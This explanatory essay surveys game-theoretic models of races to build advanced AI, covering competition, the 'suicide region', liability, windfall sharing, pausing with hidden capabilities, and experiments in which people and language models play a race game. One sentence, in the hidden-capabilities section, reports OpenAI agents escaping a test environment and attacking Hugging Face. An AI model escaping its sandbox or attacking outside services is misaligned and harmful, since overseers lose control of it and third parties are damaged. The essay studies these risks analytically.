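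Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are very similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments instead of running their own. This second effect is hard to see among the leading AI companies, which release new models every few weeks. For AI, the argument that more competitors mean more danger looks stronger than the argument against it, though adding a fourth lab to three may make little difference.

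### How a small prize can cause total recklessness

The number of competitors matters less in Polborn's model than how decisive the contest is. With two competitors and a disaster ten times as bad as winning is good, raising *d* has these effects:

| Decisiveness (*d*) | Chance of winning with a 1% lead | Lowest equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 57% | 42% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |

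The prize is the same in every row, but at *d* = 300 either competitor can capture nearly all of it by being very slightly less careful than the other. The last row assumes that the technology can be that dangerous. Polborn shows that for any prize, however small, if decisiveness is high enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restrictions.

How decisive a contest must be to create a serious risk of disaster depends on how much the competitors value winning. Polborn reports that Arthur Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. If two competitors would accept only that much risk in return for certain victory, the decisiveness of the contest, *d*, would have to be about 150,000 for the equilibrium risk to reach 10%. A competitor with a lead of one part in 100,000 would then win about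 four times out of five. No market for AI models is close to that decisive. The result is more worrying when competitors value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a disaster.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a very large disaster may not make everyone wait. In the model, two states near the end of a race can each deploy AGI now or let the other go first.

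As in the earlier derivation, let *W* be the prize, *D* the loss each side suffers in a disaster, and *p* the probability of a disaster. The first state loses *I* by deploying, and the second receives a share *S* of the prize.

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Going first | (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)*W* − *pD* − *I* |
| Going second | (1 − *p*)*SW* − *pD* |

A disaster hurts both states whoever causes it, so *pD* is in both rows and cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever

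$$W>\frac{I}{(1-2S)(1-p)}$$

no matter how large *D* is. Suppose that *W* = 10, *D* = 90, *p* = 20% and *I* = 4, and that the second state gets nothing. Going first is worth −14 and going second −18. If the disaster becomes twice as bad, they are worth −32 and −36. Going first is better by 4 in both cases.

With these numbers, a state goes first if the prize is above 5. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 27.5, or above 50 if the disaster is twice as bad. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. The region widens as the disaster gets worse.

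Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not attack survives. The harm from a nuclear war is a reason only against attacking, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the deterrent.

### When the disaster doesn't cancel

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys at once and at the same risk. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 instead of −18, and the full risk of disaster counts against deploying. Tan acknowledges the difference from the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, but replies that rivals accelerate by default once a race is under way. Some racers say they would accept a joint pause. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it,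 and *Racing to Ruin* quotes him as answering, "I think so."

The disaster also affects a state's decision if the state's own speed adds to the risk. A state might have to skip the final safety tests to go first. In the example, going first stops being worthwhile if skipping them adds more than 4 percentage points to the 20% risk. If the disaster is twice as bad, that limit falls to about 2 points. A worse disaster therefore makes the state more careful, which is the opposite of what happens in the suicide region.

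In *Racing to Ruin*, each advance by the leading firm adds hazard, and a firm keeps going only while the proportional gain in its profits exceeds that hazard. In one example, where firms can see each other stop, competing firms advance the technology to at most 3.5 units. Doubling the hazard at every level lowers the limit to 1.7. Rivalry still does harm, because at the original hazard the firms would stop at 1.0 if they weren't competing for market share.

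Fear of a disaster can even speed up a race if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a state thinks its own AI is 5 percentage points less likely to cause a disaster than its rival's. Going first is then worth an extra 5% of *D*, which is 4.5 in the first example and 9 if the disaster is twice as bad. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in the reasons that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have given for competing.

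Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It might speed up the race if every competitor blamed its rivals' carelessness. But if competitors concluded that haste by the system's builder had caused the accident, then by the same calculation each would have a reason to slow down.

### Mergers and public projects

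Having fewer firms reduces the danger in some models but not in others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some settings. In the invented race, going from four firms to two cuts the risk from 27% to 20%. In Polborn's model, merging ten competitors into two raises the risk. Only a merger into one would remove it, but that single developer would hold the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman fear.

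Merged labs would also combine their chips, data and discoveries, which could help them develop AI faster. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to more players and concludes that if cooperation speeds up development, it raises the expected damage unless labs pay a fee that reflects the increase.

Competition law is another obstacle. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people in the labs worry that even working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they allow. There is good reason to be suspicious of such requests. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A merger is also unlikely to include both American and Chinese labs. Consolidation within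 each country could leave two national champions, and two is the worst number of competitors in Polborn's model.

A government could instead enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. One objection is that a cautious project will rarely win. Suppose a public project joins two firms in the invented race, with the same budget as each of them, and spends only 5% of it on speed. It wins about 11% of the time. The firms raise their spending on speed from 20% to 21% of their budgets, and the overall risk falls only from 20% to 19%.

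The project does more good if the firms benefit from its success. If each values a safe public AGI as much as its own victory, the firms cut their spending on speed to 17%, and the risk falls to 15%. In Polborn's model, though, the project would not make anyone safer, because the least careful competitor would still determine the risk for everyone.

### Liability

Liability would make the developer that deploys an unsafe AI pay a penalty that its rival does not, so the penalty would not cancel out between them. In Tan's example, going first is better by 4, so any expected penalty above 4 is enough to stop it. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the penalty after a disaster must be above 20. To prevent every deployment that would leave the two states worse off in total, the penalty must be 2*D*, or 180, because each deployment puts both states at risk.

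Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the worst disasters would leave no one to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this penalty is certain, it can be much smaller than one that applies only after a disaster. In the example, a deposit of 36 would have the same effect as a liability of 180. The scheme works only if the certifiers can tell a safe AI from a dangerous one.

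Firms may also worry more about their rivals than about rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that for many AI companies, falling behind is probably the most salient threat to their survival. It recommends mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would require at least minimum safety measures from every firm. Liability faces a more basic problem between states, because no authority can make the United States or China pay a deposit. A state that expected to dominate the world might also think dominance was worth the money.

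### Sharing the winnings

The other way to change Tan's comparison is to make losing less bad. In the example, going first stops being better once the second state receives a quarter of the prize. To prevent every deployment that is bad for the two states together, that share has to be 45%.

One proposal for companies is a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to a race like the one in the founding model. The founding model's logic suggests that the clause could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If two fully hostile teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33% when the winner gives the loser a fifth of the prize. If the winner gives a third, both teams choose total safety.

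Promising the second state a generous share can delay deployment. If that state receives half the prize and pays none of the deployment costs, both states would rather go second, even once the AI is safe. This resembles the free-riding that Choi and colleagues describe. Tan is willing to accept some delay, because people can recover from getting AGI late but not from extinction.

Enforcement is a harder problem because the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. A windfall clause also covers only money, not the military advantage that states want. Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with inspections of how close each side is to AGI, since inspections alone could provoke a last-minute sprint by a state that saw its rival about to win. Inspectors still could not force the winner to share the prize.

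## How much rivalry speeds development, and when rivals slow down

In most of the models so far, competition makes AI development faster or riskier. They leave open how large the effect is and whether rivals could slow down without being forced to. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the size of the effect with a model of three competing labs. Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two firms to examine whether rivals could slow down voluntarily.

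### What a lab does with its computing power

Each of the three labs divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. A lab chooses once what share to spend on capability research, and customers get the rest. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months.

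A lab that halves the share of its computing power spent on research takes less than twice as long to finish. This is because its total computing power doubles every six months, its models get better at helping with research, and doubling the computing power spent on research makes research only about 40% faster. By Gan's formula, a lab that cuts this share from 50% to 25% finishes after 22 months.

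The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Half of the hazard comes from training each stronger AI model, and the other half builds up over the months that a dangerous one is in use. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each stage, but it also means spending more months at each stage. In the main version of the model, the extra research time lowers the hazard much more than the extra months raise it. If safety research had no effect, slowing down would only add danger, and nobody in the model would do it.

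### The price of a month

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the race. When the labs race, *V* is 0.083, or 8.3%, and a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Cutting the total hazard by 0.01 makes survival about 1% more likely, so a lab can compare *V* directly with the percentage of its expected payoff that it would lose by waiting a month.

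Suppose first that a common rule makes every lab wait a month. Their profits arrive a month later, which lowers the present value of those profits by the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. The industry loses nothing else, because some lab will still win the prize. The labs as a group therefore accept another month of delay as long as *V* is above *r*.

Now suppose that each of *N* labs decides for itself, but arriving early doesn't help it win the prize. One lab's delay reduces the total hazard by only *V*/*N*, because its AI accounts for one *N*th of the danger. The other labs benefit too, but the lab counts only its own benefit. It accepts the month's delay if *V*/*N* is above *r*, so *V* has to be above *Nr*. With three labs, this externality raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%.

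In a race, a lab that waits also loses some of its chance of winning. Gan measures how decisive a head start is by κ (kappa), where each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ. With κ = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

For example, let the prize be worth 300 and each lab's other business 100. Three level labs each expect 200. If one of them arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. That costs it about 5, or 2.5% of what it expected. In general the cost is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is above *r* plus this cost, which means

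$$V>Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

With three labs, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as would justify the delay under a common rule.

### How large the effect is

The labs slow down until *V* has fallen to the level at which they refuse another month. This level, the hurdle, leads to very different races:

| | Hurdle (a month) | Share spent on research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
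|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that each count all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% still allows some research because it is a share of a rapidly growing total. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, and 0.06% of it is then more than everything the lab had at the start. That much growth is a bold assumption. If the rule may delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival is close behind, the best common share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

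How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on what changes first. A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. The average over the two orders is 65%.

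The two answers differ because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Removing the contest alone cuts the risk by 63 points, and removing the externality alone cuts it by 42. These cuts add up to more than the whole gap, so there is no single correct percentage to attribute to the contest.

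### Why the 75% is not a result

The first row of the table lists assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gives them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make AI safe. Gan adds the 50% research share and chooses κ so that racing labs pick that share.

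The model attributes to competition whatever the labs' other motives can't explain, so it does not measure how strongly competition drives them. At a research share of 50%, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3%, but discounting and the externality would justify refusing a delay only if it reduced the hazard by 0.75% or less. The labs may also refuse because they don't believe the danger is that large.

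The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average. If it is 10%, a month's delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.63%, and labs would devote at least half their computing power to research even if speed did not improve their chance of winning. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, but notes that the model's figure should be higher than these estimates because it assumes a race at full speed.

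The results also depend on how decisive the contest is (κ), which nobody has measured for AI. If it were half as decisive, the labs would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend 95% on research, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would be 81%. If the danger is large and the labs know it, only a strong contest can explain why they move so fast, and a rule binding all of them could remove most of the risk.

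### One lab slows down alone

A lab might hope that its own restraint would persuade its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model they do, but only slightly.

| Restrained lab's research share | Its rivals' share | Risk if only this lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The restrained lab's chance of winning falls to about 1%. Its restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule would, a little less than the third one might expect from one of three labs. This assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger. If the danger depended only on the most capable lab, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one lab's restraint would make no difference as long as a rival at the same level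 kept racing.

Anthropic has decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs finished six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 31%. But Anthropic may finish less than six weeks late, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a modeling estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He expects a longer delay from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research. If the company kept to this plan throughout the race, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

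Amodei thinks restraint can also spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", which Gan's model leaves out. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for publishing safety research or letting outsiders evaluate models, which reduce a company's lead only slightly. It seems less likely to persuade rivals to slow down, because a company that copied a long delay would give up customers and a chance at the prize. Amodei himself thinks legislation is necessary.

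### Rules and open publication

The AI Futures Project proposes a common rule that would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a 5% limit on capability research cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, even if safety research stays at 5%.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, does not limit research spending. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since a lab still gains as much from speed as before. This follows almost directly from the model, in which labs choose only how much to spend on research.

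The accord might still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their research shares. Without that rule, racing labs offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%. That leaves no computing power for customers, which the labs accept only because the model doesn't count revenue during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the extra safety.

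Requiring every lab to publish its findings about capabilities immediately would slow the labs without limiting anyone's research. All the labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest and the externality would both disappear. One lab's research would bring the end of the race forward by the same amount for everyone and add to a danger that everyone shares, so the lab would compare *V* with *r*, as it would under a common rule. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the same pace as under that rule.

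The result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. A lab that could wait a few months before publishing would have a head start for that long, and private research would bring back part of the race. Published findings would also help foreign rivals. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so it leaves out the danger that somebody uses the findings to build a weapon.

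The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower version that avoids some of these problems. Companies would publish the code and results of their required safety research, with limited exceptions. A regulator may be unable to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that secretly did capability research would pay for it and then have to share the benefits with its competitors.

### When two firms prefer to pace

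In Gan's model, labs choose their research share once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down or speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond, because each chooses its speed, from zero to full, at every moment. The hazard begins above a safety threshold that rises at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. Pacing means advancing along that threshold.

Before any disaster, a firm that advances at full speed increases its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a rate β. In an example adapted from the paper to use yearly rates, α is 20%, β is 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm discounts future profits at 30% a year, and above the threshold the hazard is a constant 9% a year.

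If both firms pace, their profits grow by half of 20% − 10%, or 5% a year. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of its current profits. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so each is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years. Both prefer pacing. In general, racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of their profits, and they prefer to pace if the hazard λ is at least as large:

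$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here the right side is 5% a year. If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

### Why they may still race

At a hazard of 9%, both firms prefer pacing, but each would gain by racing if its rival never responded. The racing firm's profits would grow by 15% a year and it would be worth about 4.2, compared with 4 from pacing. Each keeps pacing only because it expects the other to start racing too, which would lower its value to 3.4.

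A firm may also be unable to start pacing on its own. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and a year's full-speed progress ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety research, the rival catches up in two years. The leader's gain from slowing down depends on what the rival does next.

| Hazard above the threshold | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, rival races on | Leader slows, rival then paces | Possible equilibria |
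|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.17 | 3.79 | 3.70 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 3.40 | 3.70 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 3.22 | 3.70 | Pacing |

At 4%, the firms do better by racing even if each can count on the other to pace. At 9%, the leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. At 12%, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never will, because the leader gets two safe years first. Fudenberg and Koh find that the boundary between the last two cases is (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% in the example. That is how much racing adds to the growth of a firm's own profits when its rival's behavior doesn't change.

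If the two firms were level at the threshold and had to choose once and for all, these three hazards would produce a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Being able to react to each other makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma and removes the bad equilibrium from the stag hunt. It doesn't help in the deadlock, because neither firm wants to pace.

The middle case matches what some executives have said. According to *Racing to Ruin*, at the January 2026 meeting where Hassabis supported a joint pause, Amodei said he would prefer one too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, firms need no outside enforcement if each expects the other to pace and to respond to racing. But executives' statements are weak evidence that real firms are in this region, because a company that wanted to race would also benefit from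 convincing its rivals that it was willing to slow down.

The 5% and 10% boundaries depend on how fast profits can grow. If racing affected profits ten times as strongly, the boundaries would be 50% and 100% a year, and firms would race despite enormous risks. This is worrying in a fast-growing industry. But the model assumes racing keeps profits growing at the same rate forever, so it overstates the reward for racing if the fast growth is temporary.

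Firms can also start pacing too late, because the hazard continues while they wait for safety research to catch up. In the example with a 9% hazard, two evenly matched firms would rather wait than race only if the wait were shorter than about 15 months. If catching up would take longer, they would keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace from the start.

Faster safety research helps by making pacing a smaller sacrifice. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. In Gan's model, by contrast, making safety research 25% more productive leads racing labs to raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The results differ because Gan's labs cannot agree to move at whatever speed is safe.

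### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built, including unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a rival sees new capabilities only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces ends up ahead by half a year of full-speed progress. Even if the rival then races too, it never catches up.

Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium. In the example, it depends on the hazard as follows:

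| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

A lag of a few months would prevent pacing only if the danger were barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. But the longest lag that still allows pacing shrinks as the industry speeds up. If all the rates in the example were ten times as high, it would fall from 0.9 years to about a month. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

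A model can do damage before customers use it, as happened when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. So this version's assumption that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it looks wrong. A firm that races in secret would face the danger sooner, which gives it a reason to hold back. But it could also use the hidden model to speed up its research, which makes cheating more attractive.

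Secret work may also become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than six months because the follower had been learning from the leader's progress, and has less to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

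The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring. In the example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not agree on a pause. These durations depend on invented costs, but the mechanism also applies to companies. A lag that was harmless at the start of a pause may be too long two years later, unless the agreement also limits the growth of computing power.

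Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but, as Gan notes, doesn't require anyone to publish their results. If only the company sees the results, an audit might make its models safer, but it would not reassure a rival.

More transparency doesn't always help, even when firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and it suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Both firms race until disaster if this suspicion is strong, but they may both stop immediately if it is moderate. When each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, however, it may prefer to wait for proof before stopping, so neither stops first. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops first loses very little before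 its rival follows.

### Threats in a repeated game

Firms can also base their choices on past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Both pace until one breaks away, after which both race forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger, and it also works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that in each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats alone gets 5. Under the grim trigger strategy, each player cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. A player then does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If cheating takes two rounds to notice, that chance must be at least 71%. Slow detection therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, much as it does in the AI model.

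But every round of the simple game starts afresh, so a cheater keeps only its winnings, whereas in the AI race it also keeps its lead. A firm that punishes a cheater there by racing also endangers itself, so its rival may doubt that it would follow through. In Fudenberg and Koh's result, the threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 10% in the example. When the effective hazard is above that level, the firms don't need the threat, because neither gains by breaking away.

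Under a grim trigger, a single false accusation of cheating also starts a permanent race. If there were a 5% chance of one each year, the chance of a permanent race starting within ten years would be about 40%. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never make this mistake, because they observe each other accurately, even if late. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyzes a similar trigger in a simpler dilemma and also leaves out false alarms. It treats lasting cooperation on AI as a hypothesis still to be tested. Real firms would probably need a milder threat, such as speeding up for a few months and then offering to pace again, although this would deter cheating less.

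### Where the assumptions matter most

Both models hold safety effort fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Pacing could raise that rate if the firms moved researchers and chips into safety work, or lower it if safety researchers need the most advanced AI models to make progress. If pacing halved the speed of safety research in the example, from 50% to 25% of full speed, the two boundaries would rise to 7.5% and 15%, and the firms would no longer want to pace at a hazard of 6%.

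*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab in which a regulator decides how much computing power goes to safety research. In the model, moving some computing power from serving customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Some of the danger attributed to speed in the racing model could therefore be reduced without slowing development. But Gan's lab has no competitors, and labs in a race might respond to the extra safety by moving faster.

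A model with only two firms makes pacing look easier than it is. In an industry of five, if the hazard still depended only on the most capable firm, one firm that refused to pace could create as much danger as five that raced, and it would take business from the other four. Each firm would also have to watch four rivals instead of one. The firms might still manage to stop together if they could all see who had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, the main result under perfect transparency also holds for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and have a reason to follow.

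The least realistic assumption is that everyone agrees on the danger. As in the one-shot games, a firm that thinks the danger is small will race, and a warier rival that knows this does better by racing too. In the example with two firms, both race if one puts the hazard at 4% a year and the other at 9%. Letting each firm fully inspect the other's models would not solve this, because they could agree on how capable the models are and still disagree about how dangerous it is to build the next one.

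## How people and language models play race games

The players in the earlier models know the payoffs and work out their best choice. To see what happens without that assumption, researchers have had paid volunteers, language models, and groups of experts and officials play out races. The volunteers responded surprisingly little to the size of the danger.

### A race with a private risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, puts two participants in charge of rival companies. In each round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

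The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the two are tied, they split the 100 points. In each round, each company also gets 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

Unsafe choices build up a risk that the winner loses everything it has earned. The risk is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser keeps its points whatever it did. A company that sticks to one choice throughout can expect these points:

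| Company | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With these two plans, the 10% version is a deadlock, because both companies prefer an unsafe race. The other two versions are stag hunts. But a company can also play just one unsafe round, which is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. In a nine-round race, that round carries a risk of only 10% even if the maximum is 90%. The company can then expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

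### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 finished. Each earned £2 for taking part and could earn another £2 by winning the race. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter, and measured them by offering a choice of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The gamble a person picked did not predict how safely they raced.

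The researchers added the 10% version later, after a revised model led them to expect a clearer difference there. The difference was clearer, but the evidence is fairly weak. The 10% group took part after the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

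The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this effect may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than replies to particular moves. When the analysis accounts for such differences, the effect shrinks by more than half and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

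The experiment gives weaker support than the paper's title suggests for the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. After a round in which both players had played safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant and depends on including their first choice in the analysis. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe choices put people ahead, so the leaders include many people who like playing unsafe. Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

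A company that has fallen behind also has a financial reason to play unsafe. Only a winner can lose its earnings, so a company that is going to lose anyway can collect the extra points without risk. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model neglect safety for much the same reason.

The experiment shows that people will keep taking risks in a race even when both sides lose a lot by it. Two players who always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90% would lose almost nine tenths of what they would have earned by both playing safe. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry.

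The experiment also cannot show how people treat a danger to others, because an unsafe company risks only its own winnings. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin someone else, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm. The most any participant could lose was a few pounds.

### What language models did

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the same game. Each model raced against a copy of itself, ten times at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

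Some models responded to the level of risk far more than people did, and others hardly responded to it. The last row of the table shows what Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts, in which players copy strategies that earn more.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
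| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

None of these players comes close to the prediction at all three levels. The evolutionary model matches people's behavior more closely only if payoffs influence its players 200 times less and they experiment at random more often. The Gemini models' behavior changes in the predicted direction but remains reckless. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner that played unsafe as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did would have a 63% chance of losing everything.

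Claude Opus 5 had the most clear-cut policy. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate of 33% implies that it also chose Safe when the risk was 60%. The table of payoffs shows that this is the best fixed plan for two identical players. But Opus was playing a copy of itself, which is an unusually predictable rival, so the result doesn't show what it would do against Gemini, or what two companies would do if they didn't trust each other.

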